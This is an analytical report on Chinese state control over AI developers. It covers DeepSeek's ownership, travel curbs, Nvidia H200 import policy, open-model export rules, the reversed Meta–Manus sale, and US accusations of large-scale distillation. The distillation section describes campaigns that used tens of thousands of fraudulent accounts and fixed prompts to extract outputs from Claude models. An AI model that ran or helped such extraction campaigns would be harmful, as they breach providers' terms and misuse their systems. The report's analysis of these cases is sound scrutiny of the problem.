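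Small "golden" shares give the government more definite powers. In 2021 a state-owned company partly backed by the internet regulator's investment fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. State-linked investors took similar stakes in subsidiaries of Weibo and Alibaba. Most known cases involve businesses that carry news, video or social media, where the party cares most about content. The AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is even smaller, but a golden share's power comes from the special rights attached to it, and nobody has reported any for the fund.

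China has quickly tightened travel restrictions on AI talent. In 2025 the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. By May 2026 selected people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). Officials chose them for their importance to the country, regardless of rank. By September some of their spouses and children needed approval too, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). It is unclear how many people the rules cover. The travel rules come closer than the state's other instruments to direct control over named individuals at private developers, and Beijing did not need shares or board seats to impose them.

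Regulators can also question a company's executives and staff in person, as officials from the internet regulator did at DeepSeek and Moonshot in September 2026, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026). The American developer Anthropic had just accused both companies of passing their own customers' requests to its Claude models. In one of Anthropic's examples, retold in Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*, the requests came from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police. If the accusation is right, DeepSeek sent Chinese police data to an American company, and the regulator acted only after Anthropic had made this public. A government closely directing DeepSeek is unlikely to have allowed this. The visit also shows how easily officials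 can get access to the company once they have a reason.

### Whether a company can refuse

Remler makes the strongest version of the case for latent control, arguing that "no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse" a request from the party. On this view, it matters little who owns DeepSeek or whether Liang agrees with the government, because the party tolerates no independent centres of power and its intelligence and cybersecurity laws let it demand help from anyone. A foreign government that relies on Chinese models is therefore exposed even if the party has so far asked for nothing.

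The US Department of Homeland Security reasoned in much the same way when it ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order calls DeepSeek "privately owned" and relies on security flaws in the products and on the access that Chinese law gives the government to private companies' systems. The department dated the order 24 July, before the state-owned companies invested, so its case did not depend on their investment. Latent control is a reasonable basis for a rule about government computers, because an agency can switch to another model and loses little if the party would never have asked for the data.

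The argument is weaker as a description of how companies behave. Remler accepts that practical difficulties slow the military's adoption of commercial AI, and some Chinese companies have refused official requests. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that Tencent and Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, had declined to give their customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. Ant began sharing such data with the central bank's own system in 2021, after the government had blocked its stock market listing and ordered it to restructure. That year the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York although the internet regulator had urged it to wait. The regulator had Didi's apps removed from Chinese app stores and fined the company 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), and Didi left the New York exchange.

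Both episodes support Remler on the outcome, since the companies eventually gave way. But Ant held out for about two years, and Didi evidently thought it could get away with ignoring the regulator. A Chinese company can refuse an agency, at least for a time, when the top leadership has not taken a side, but probably not once the leadership has decided to make it comply.

William Norris, a political scientist, set out a more general account in *Chinese Economic Statecraft* (2016). Norris asked when the Chinese state can control the companies and funds it would like to use for its foreign policy, and did not assume that it always can, even when it owns them. The answer depended on five conditions:

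- whether the company's goals are compatible with the state's
- whether the parts of the state agree with one another
- how many companies the state has to supervise
- whether the company reports directly to the state
- whether the state has more money, staff and expertise than the company

These conditions only partly favor state control of DeepSeek. Liang shares the government's wish for technological self-reliance, and DeepSeek has adapted its models to Huawei's chips, but his main goal is AGI. China has few leading developers, which makes them easier to supervise, but Liang answers to no ministry and no party office chose him. The government has far more money than DeepSeek, yet the regulator apparently did not know where the company was sending its customers' requests.

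The parts of the state also seem to disagree about open models. In July 2026 Xi Jinping praised open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai, and Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that officials were considering export limits on advanced models. The heads of Chinese labs told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026) that they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models' weights. Graylin suggests that the labs did not yet know about the proposed limits, that officials were still arguing, or that the limits were narrow. The October draft fits the last explanation best but does not rule out the others. Under Norris's conditions, a company has the most freedom while officials are still arguing.

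The legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025) studied company constitutions and government contracts at firms such as Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, a European Corporate Governance Institute working paper. They found that the state usually holds a minority stake in private AI companies and influences strategic decisions through board seats and preferred shares, while executives, often the founders, handle daily management. This is good evidence about formal arrangements, but it cannot settle the argument with Remler, because a company's constitution would not record an official's phone call to a founder. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents do not capture every channel of influence.

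Graylin reports that central and local governments are both seeking shares in start-ups, and that firms planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can become a liability there. Graylin names no companies, so it is hard to know how often they succeed. If they do, they are refusing the state something it wants, which Remler's claim does not allow for. The firms' fear is reasonable, because even a small state stake can affect how a company is described. Graylin called DeepSeek "partially state-owned" before the autumn round, when the only reported state holding was the AI fund's stake of about 0.3%.

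### What shares, votes and laws show

The state's stake in DeepSeek is good evidence that state institutions expect to benefit from the company's success. It also gives officials a reason to protect the company, and perhaps to ask it for favours. But the state holds only a twentieth of the shares, nearly all of them non-voting, which is poor evidence that it runs the company.

The votes show that Liang still makes the ordinary decisions at DeepSeek, such as which model to train or whom to hire. Foreign assessors should be ready to revise this judgement, because the planned listing will require regulators' approval and a published prospectus. If the prospectus shows that the AI fund has chosen a director or holds a veto, the state's formal influence will be much greater than its 0.3% suggests.

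If the Chinese government overruled Liang, the law would let it stop a launch, demand data or keep a founder in the country. It has already used some of these powers on private developers. The powers mostly let it forbid and inspect, but ordering a company to make a scientific breakthrough is harder because its researchers can work slowly or move to another Chinese employer. An assessor worried about data reaching Chinese intelligence should therefore give the law much more weight than who owns DeepSeek. Liang's plans and his supply of chips are better evidence of what DeepSeek's next model will be than the law or ownership.

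## Nvidia chips, open models and the sale of Manus

A government's power over a company matters most when the two want different things. Between 2025 and late 2026, Chinese companies and officials had reason to disagree about whether to buy American chips, whether to publish the weights of advanced models, and whether the founders of Manus could sell the start-up to Meta.

### From the H20 to the H200

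Most developers prefer to train models on chips from the American company Nvidia. US export controls have kept its best chips out of China since 2022, so Nvidia designed a slower one, the H20, that it could sell there. The Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent still ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025, according to The Information. Washington stopped the sales in April and said in July that it would allow them again.

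Beijing itself then began to discourage the purchases. On 31 July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In August officials urged companies to avoid the chip. In September the regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. According to an article on SoylentNews, Beijing's stated reason was that Chinese chips had become just as capable. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November that large H20 orders had never materialised and that H20 sales for the quarter were about $50 million.

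The H200 was harder for Beijing to turn down because it is about six times as powerful as the H20, and no Chinese chip could match it. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Chinese regulators called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked them to assess how many H200s they needed, according to UDN's timeline *美中審批卡關 輝達推動H200晶片銷中相關時間軸* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance were each preparing to order more than 200,000.

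Over the next eight months Beijing changed its position several times. Customs officers blocked H200 imports while Chinese companies' orders passed two million, according to MPost's *China Clears Major Tech Firms To Buy Over 400K Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026). In late January officials approved more than 400,000 of the chips for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, but on terms so strict that the companies did not turn the approvals into orders. By May Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but they held back from buying after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

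In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s if they said how many they wanted and why. The total might be below 200,000, less than half of what companies had asked for, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The first small deliveries arrived in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

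In early November two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing to let them in. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, according to the same report, which CNA published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Later that month Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, but gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At mainland prices of a year earlier, that would have paid for very roughly 65,000 chips, which is much closer to the number that companies reportedly received than to the number in Hong Kong.

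Washington also kept chips out. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) summarised licensing data released by the US House Foreign Affairs Committee. The first two figures below come from those data and include chips from AMD, Nvidia's American competitor.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Sellers asked Washington for permission to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
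| Washington approved | 879,868 |
| Beijing was considering letting in, July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 |
| In Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Each of several large companies had obtained, November 2026 | about 10,000 |

Alibaba wanted about 950,000 chips and received American permission for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. So even if Beijing had approved every import, Alibaba would have had far fewer than it wanted. But the chips in Hong Kong still needed Beijing's permission, not Washington's.

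### What the companies did instead

None of the four companies openly defied the restrictions, but prices suggest that Chinese buyers still wanted the chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Small quantities were coming in through intermediaries.

Companies also looked for substitutes. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that US rules still allowed, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. They wanted the cards mainly for inference, or running trained models. The orders were worth over $35 billion at list price, but Nvidia warned partners that they might get only 5% to 10% of what they had requested.

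Many developers trained their models abroad. Practitioners in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues that the most advanced Chinese models still relied largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which developers accessed through partners outside China. Moonshot has allegedly used some in Southeast Asia.

Beijing therefore got its way on imports, but the companies still did much of their most demanding work on American hardware. Officials may not have minded, because rented chips in Malaysia do not displace Huawei from Chinese data centres. Beijing's rule that most H200s stay outside the mainland also suggests that it cared more about the domestic chip market than about stopping its companies from using Nvidia chips altogether.

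### The cost of moving to Huawei

Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative, the Ascend series. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that these chips were about two generations behind the leading ones. The chips are slower, and switching to them also takes engineering time that could be spent improving the model, because developers have spent years writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. To move a model to Ascend, engineers have to replace or rewrite the routines that carry out its basic calculations, check that the results still match, and then tune how thousands of chips exchange data.

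Training is harder to move to other chips than inference because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, and one fault can stall them all. In inference, a company runs a finished model and can spread customers' requests over many small groups of chips, so a fault affects fewer requests. Beijing's July terms reflected this difference, as they would let companies buy some H200s for training but wanted them to use Chinese processors first for inference.

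DeepSeek struggled to switch to Huawei chips in 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of its R1 model, and that Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek still could not complete a training run on them, so it trained on Nvidia chips and used Huawei's for inference. James also describes a leaked transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, in which Liang Wenfeng said the company wanted 200,000 Huawei chips but its supply was 16,000. If the transcript is genuine, DeepSeek could not have moved all its work to Huawei chips.

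Others have had more success. Zhipu trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Ascend chips. At the Shanghai conference, Huawei displayed a system that links up to 8,192 chips to make up for the weakness of each one. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin, expects the system's first users to be Huawei, state-backed clouds and telecoms companies. Triolo thinks Moonshot and Alibaba will move inference and smaller training jobs first, and shift their main training only when Huawei's system proves reliable or Nvidia's supply becomes too risky.

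Beijing's policy may serve the companies' long-term interests, even though they prefer Nvidia. Washington has cut off their supply of chips before and could do so again, so all of them would benefit from a good Chinese alternative. Huawei's products will improve faster if demanding customers use them and report the faults. But each developer would rather train on Nvidia chips and leave that work to its competitors. Even Alibaba, which designs its own AI chips and so gains something from a protected market, tried to buy 950,000 chips from American companies. By restricting all the developers at once, Beijing may be solving a problem that they could not solve separately.

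### The claim that open models are a state strategy

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. In their fourth finding, they call the distribution of weights "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". They add that state policy and capital back the strategy, and that it has begun to make money. They compare the models to cheap telecoms equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought for years before Congress paid $5 billion to have it removed.

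The chairmen's most direct evidence is an instruction from the State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It shows that the government wants foreigners to use Chinese models, but it is weaker evidence of why companies publish them. Alibaba and DeepSeek were both releasing weights in 2023. Kristy Loke, another of Graylin's co-authors, thinks Beijing put more emphasis on openness after DeepSeek's models did well abroad. In her account, the companies acted first and the government adopted a policy that was already working. But she also traces official support for open innovation to the American sanctions of 2018, so the companies were hardly going against the government's wishes.

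The chairmen also quote researchers at a state academy who described a combination of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" that would make foreigners depend on Chinese technology. The phrase describes well what open release might achieve, but it would be much stronger evidence of a plan if an official had used it in an instruction to a developer. Allison's warning that an analyst can find a rationale for any government act applies equally to Chinese scholars explaining their own country's success.

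The chairmen argue that leading developers can bear heavy losses because they have state investors and subsidised computing. State support probably lets some of them give models away for longer. But DeepSeek had no outside shareholders when it published its most famous models, so it did not need state capital to release them.

Some developers now require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. The chairmen see this as a sign that China is starting to profit from dependence. A company with no interest in national strategy might well do the same, attracting users with a free product and then charging the biggest ones. By Kovacic and colleagues' standard, the new licences are weak evidence of a national strategy because they are about as likely under either explanation.

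Much of the evidence the committees gathered themselves concerned American demand for Chinese models. They asked for documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Those companies can explain why they use Chinese models, but probably not why Chinese companies publish them. The committees also received classified briefings and wrote a classified annex, which may contain better evidence.

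### What lab leaders and officials said in July

At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Chinese lab leaders told Graylin that they release open models for commercial reasons. They also described Alibaba's decision to keep some of its models closed as a business matter. Chinese customers do pay little for text models and general assistants, so a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from abroad, where free weights attract users.

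Lab leaders have a reason to appear independent when they speak to foreigners, since they would lose customers if they were seen as an arm of the state. Only their account of their own motives contradicts the House report. Their statement that nobody had pressed them to close their models is consistent with it, because a government that wanted companies to publish weights would have no reason to press them to stop.

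In the same month, however, Huang and Li reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Beijing was reconsidering its approach to open models. Officials had until recently welcomed the spread of Chinese models as a form of soft power, but now worried that adversaries could learn technical secrets from open releases and use the technology against China. They were considering stricter reviews before release, and might make labs delay a model or withhold it from foreigners. After seeing Washington restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model, they had also concluded that governments needed tight control over powerful AI.

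Graylin offers three explanations for why the labs' account differs from the press reports: the labs did not know, officials were still arguing, or the limits were narrow. The first is the least likely. According to Huang and Li, officials had already discussed protecting technology with the labs that make China's most powerful models. Some of the people Graylin met may have missed those talks, but it is unlikely that all the leading labs were unaware of them.

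There is better evidence that officials were undecided. When the commerce ministry published its draft export controls in October, it also ordered companies to register exports of the listed technologies in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that no earlier revision of the export list had included such a step, and interprets this as Beijing collecting data to decide what to license. This suggests indecision rather than a dispute between agencies.

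The terms of the draft support the idea that the limits were narrow, at least for now. A company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- it took at least 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations to train
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten

In October no released Chinese model was known to have reached the computing threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Only four had at least two trillion parameters. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry plans simpler procedures for open-source technology, such as automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

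The limits could soon apply much more widely. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The ranking test is also vague, because a model could qualify on performance, safety, training efficiency or how often people use it, and the ministry has not said whose rankings count. An automatic licence would restrict companies very little at first, but it would give officials a list of releases and an easy way to stop one.

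The labs' account and the newspaper reports may not conflict. Huang and Li said the talks were at an early stage. A lab leader could have attended one, given an opinion about which technologies to protect, and truthfully told Graylin that nobody had applied pressure.

### Open models after the October draft

Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Five days later, the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the new controls as still a proposal. The registration requirement was in force, but the list of controlled technologies and the activities that companies must register were not settled.

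Some companies became more cautious in November. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reported that Alibaba had launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their new models' ability to help with cyberattacks. The draft rule would ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, so the companies may have been preparing for it, but they also had other reasons. Alibaba had begun to keep some models closed before the draft appeared, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models were approaching the point where they could do real harm. American developers had already limited the same abilities for months, so companies can have reasons to do this apart from Beijing's rules.

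Chinese companies kept releasing open models. On 3 December Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best model available to download. The exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to publish before the rules take effect, so the release is not strong evidence of official approval. So far the companies have mostly been able to release open models as they wished, perhaps because Beijing has not decided how much to restrict them.

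### Beijing reverses the sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and launched Manus in March 2025. After raising money from the American investor Benchmark, the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, laid off most of its staff in China and stopped offering its services there. On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion.

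Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus in January 2026. In March they stopped two of the founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks blocked the purchase and ordered the parties to cancel it, although Meta had already completed the deal and built Manus's technology into some of its products. A person familiar with the order told the *Financial Times* that it was mostly a warning to others and a source of leverage before a summit with President Trump, because a completed deal is hard to undo.

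Meta undid its purchase of Manus. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase the product out, while the founders looked for $1 billion to help buy the company back. Meta had a reason to avoid a fight, since Chinese exporters buy billions of dollars of advertising from it each year. In August Manus told some users to back up their work because it would delete data they had created since the day of the sale. On 1 September it announced that it was independent again, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*.

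The founders lost their chosen buyer, but Beijing did not ruin them. In October Manus raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent, in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Earlier press reports had put its value at $4 billion, twice what Meta had offered, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026). Manus was still based in Singapore, and the two founders had appeared at a product launch there in September, so they had evidently been able to leave China. The company was also hiring a team to make products for Chinese users, whom it had abandoned the year before.

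Foreign incorporation did not protect Manus because two of its founders were within reach of Chinese officials. The October export rules make such a move harder. A company must now register before a listed Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner or controller. Under the final rules, it would need a licence if the technology is on the restricted list. ChinaTalk says this writes the Manus decision into export law. Officials could then block a sale in advance instead of trying to reverse it months later.

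### Conflicting interests and the power to settle them

Manus is evidence both for and against the view that China's AI developers and government act as a bloc. Its founders moved abroad and sold it to an American company, but Beijing made them take it back. The government's interests conflicted with theirs, and it had the power to overrule them. Whether a company shares its government's goals is therefore a separate question from whether it must obey.

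Assessors need to know both a company's interests and the leadership's decisions, because each helps with a different forecast. The company's interests are the better guide while officials are undecided or not paying attention. An assessor who considered those interests would have expected the orders for two million H200s, the continued release of open models and Manus's move to Singapore. Once the leadership has made a decision, that decision is the better guide to anything officials can easily check, such as a shipment at customs or the sale of a company. It is a less reliable guide to what developers do where officials can't easily see, or with chips they rent abroad.

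Beijing and the largest developers did not act as a bloc on chip purchases, because the companies did not share the immediate goal behind the government's directions. Even so, Alibaba did not go on importing as many Nvidia chips as Washington allowed, so a foreign official could not have predicted its purchases from this difference in goals alone.

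## The accusation that six Chinese companies copied American models

During 2026 American AI companies, and then the American government, accused Chinese developers of copying their models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers everywhere distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the accusers said Chinese companies had distilled American models on a huge scale and against the owners' terms of use. By September three US agencies had named six companies. Six competitors doing the same thing at the same time can look like a national plan, and many people who retold the accusation described it as one.

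### From three labs to a whole sector

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of copying American models in February, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

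Anthropic traced each campaign to a single lab. It wrote that the three campaigns followed "a similar playbook", but did not claim that the labs had worked together or that Beijing had directed them. It came closest when it said that some foreign labs are subject to the Communist Party's control, which implies that the party could have directed them but doesn't claim that it did so here.

Outsiders cannot easily check these figures, because Anthropic holds the records. It also competes with the three labs and supports export controls on chips, which it argued the copying justified. But later evidence made it more plausible that Chinese developers relied on the outputs of American models. In November a person familiar with Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship model, according to *US chip curbs, distillation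 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in the Business Times.

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, sent federal agencies a memo blaming foreign entities "principally based in China" (WYSU, 2026). With that phrase, Kratsios identified where the companies were based but made no claim about who was behind them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called them "China-backed actors", and ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* described the accusation as one against China itself.

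The State Department also sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but expressed concern about extraction by "adversaries", according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. American officials normally use that word for hostile states.

The summer's accusations were narrower. In June Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of taking capabilities from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that month that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" when Chinese firms' copying amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to Axios' *White House draws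 new AI line on China* (2026). Bessent was threatening companies for their own acts, so he did not need to show that Beijing had ordered them.

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and the Shanghai developer StepFun of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' model development and wrote that "the China-based AI sector" had turned to "a comprehensive distillation strategy", likely with the Chinese government's knowledge.

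The agencies treated the industry as a single actor in that sentence. Their evidence was a list of what each company had done, which would look much the same whether the companies shared a strategy or each had its own. Some of the details are also unreliable. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, so the mistake may be only in the dates.

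Journalists again broadened the accusation. Defense One's headline, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, named China, although the accusation was against six companies. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that distillation was a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy", whereas the agencies had written about how companies build models.

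Anthropic published its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) two days after the advisory. It now counted nearly 200 million exchanges, including more than 151 million between May and July that it linked to Alibaba.

### What "coordinated" meant

The accusers and those who wrote about them often used the word "coordinated", but they did not all mean the same thing by it. The word appears in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts*, Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) and the writing of analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, among others.

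| Where the word appeared in 2026 | What was coordinated | Who or what worked together |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | hundreds of accounts sending similar requests | accounts, within one lab |
| VentureBeat, February | campaigns that three labs were "orchestrating" | unclear |
| Kratsios's memo, April | "these coordinated campaigns" | unclear |
| Fudan University, after the memo | American action against distillation | the US government and US companies |
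| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | the response they recommended | the US government, US companies and allies |
| Exame on Anthropic's report, September | a single effort linked to Alibaba | accounts, within one company |

Security engineers call accounts "coordinated" when one operator appears to be running them, and Anthropic used the word this way in February. In September it concluded that more than 3,500 accounts belonged to one effort because they all used the same fixed prompt. Accounts can be highly coordinated in this sense even if the company running them has never discussed the effort with a competitor or a ministry.

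Kratsios's memo is harder to interpret. He may have meant that each campaign coordinated its own accounts, or that the campaigns were coordinated with one another. The first meaning is more likely, because the same sentence refers to tens of thousands of accounts. But an official who read only the phrase "coordinated campaigns" could easily conclude that the companies had a joint plan. VentureBeat's wording is ambiguous in the same way, because three labs are the subject of the verb "orchestrating".

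The clearest uses of "coordinated" to describe governments and companies acting together refer to the United States. The three agencies wanted American companies, the US government and its allies to work together against distillation, and the Fudan analysts thought they already were.

### What Beijing and the companies answered

China's embassy called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. On 27 July Beijing accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and of itself distilling Chinese models, and warned of countermeasures if the United States imposed restrictions, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington* (2026). After the September advisory, Liu Chang, an embassy spokesman, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate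 attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies replied to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. In July, US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters revealed the exchange in November, in an article The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

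Beijing's answers are compatible with each other if its main objection is to the word "theft". Distillation is legal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, but breaking those terms is not the same as theft.

Moonshot issued a more specific denial, telling China's *National Business Daily* in July that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of original changes to its architecture. The three agencies later wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Both statements could be partly true. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) explains that developers build a model's basic abilities in pretraining and refine particular skills in post-training, where other models' outputs are more immediately useful. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the month before K3 came out, so its outputs could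 hardly have affected more than the last stage of K3's training.

### Between awareness and direction

The agencies wrote that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a probability of about 55% to 80%. On Healey's spectrum, a government that only knew about the copying would be ignoring it, which is several steps short of ordering it. The Next Web pointed out that the agencies had alleged awareness but not direction, and thought this caution significant in a document so specific about technique. TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba* suggested that the agencies' wording implied the government's "blessing".

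Accusing Chinese officials of knowing about the copying is a weak charge because they could have learned of it from the news. OpenAI publicly said it suspected DeepSeek in January 2025, and by July 2026 American officials had complained to Chinese regulators in person. The word "likely" is therefore needed mainly for the first months of the copying, when Chinese officials might not yet have known.

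Reuters found better evidence of what Beijing wanted when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The government documents encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper to use, but did not instruct companies to distil American models. In January, for example, eight agencies published a policy package for manufacturing that supported distillation for industrial uses, and a factory could follow it by distilling a Chinese model.

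A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that developers had also recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection for training begins. A company that was copying on the government's orders would have less need to ask. But the companies may have asked because they worried that Beijing would change its mind under American pressure.

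DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly passed customers' requests to Claude, which drew the internet regulator's attention and also counts against close direction by the government. One request, from a Kimi user whom Anthropic judged to be probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was about a person tracked by cameras in Chengdu, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. But a government could have ordered bulk copying without knowing that its companies were careless with their customers' requests.

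Beijing's conduct falls somewhere between ignoring the copying of American models and encouraging it. It openly promoted the technique, defended it when challenged and did little to stop companies from applying it to American models. In September, CyberScoop described the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed", which goes further than "awareness" but fits what Reuters found two months later. But Reuters could not have found a secret order in public documents, and the Soviet Union hid the orders behind Biopreparat for well over a decade.

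Beijing defended distillation in general and denied the particular accusations. It therefore did not make the companies' acts its own, unlike Iran, which did so with the seizure of the US embassy by defending it afterwards.

### Why six copiers are weak evidence of an order

Bayes' rule, used earlier for an invented example about open models, shows how much the copying should change an assessor's belief that the Chinese state directed it. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the assessor starts with a 20% belief. If the state did direct the copying, the chance that all six companies would copy is 0.9. If it did not, the chance is still 0.8, because the companies had much the same reasons to copy. All of them were short of computing power, and a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that an American model could answer a hard question once and a Chinese team could then reuse the answer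 in training.

In 100 hypothetical situations like this one, the state directs the companies in 20, and all six copy in 18 of those. The state gives no direction in the other 80, and all six copy in 64 of those. All six therefore copy in 82 situations, and the state directed them in 18 of these, or 22%. Learning that all six copied raises the assessor's belief that the state directed them by only two percentage points, from 20% to 22%. An assessor who began at 50% would end at 53%.

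Treating the six companies as six independent pieces of evidence would be a serious mistake. They faced the same chip shortage and could use the same American models, and each knew that a competitor might gain by copying if it did not. If the assessor gave each company a 50% chance of copying without an order and multiplied the six chances together, the chance that all six would copy without one would appear to be less than 2%, and the assessor's belief that the copying was directed would jump from 20% to about 94%.

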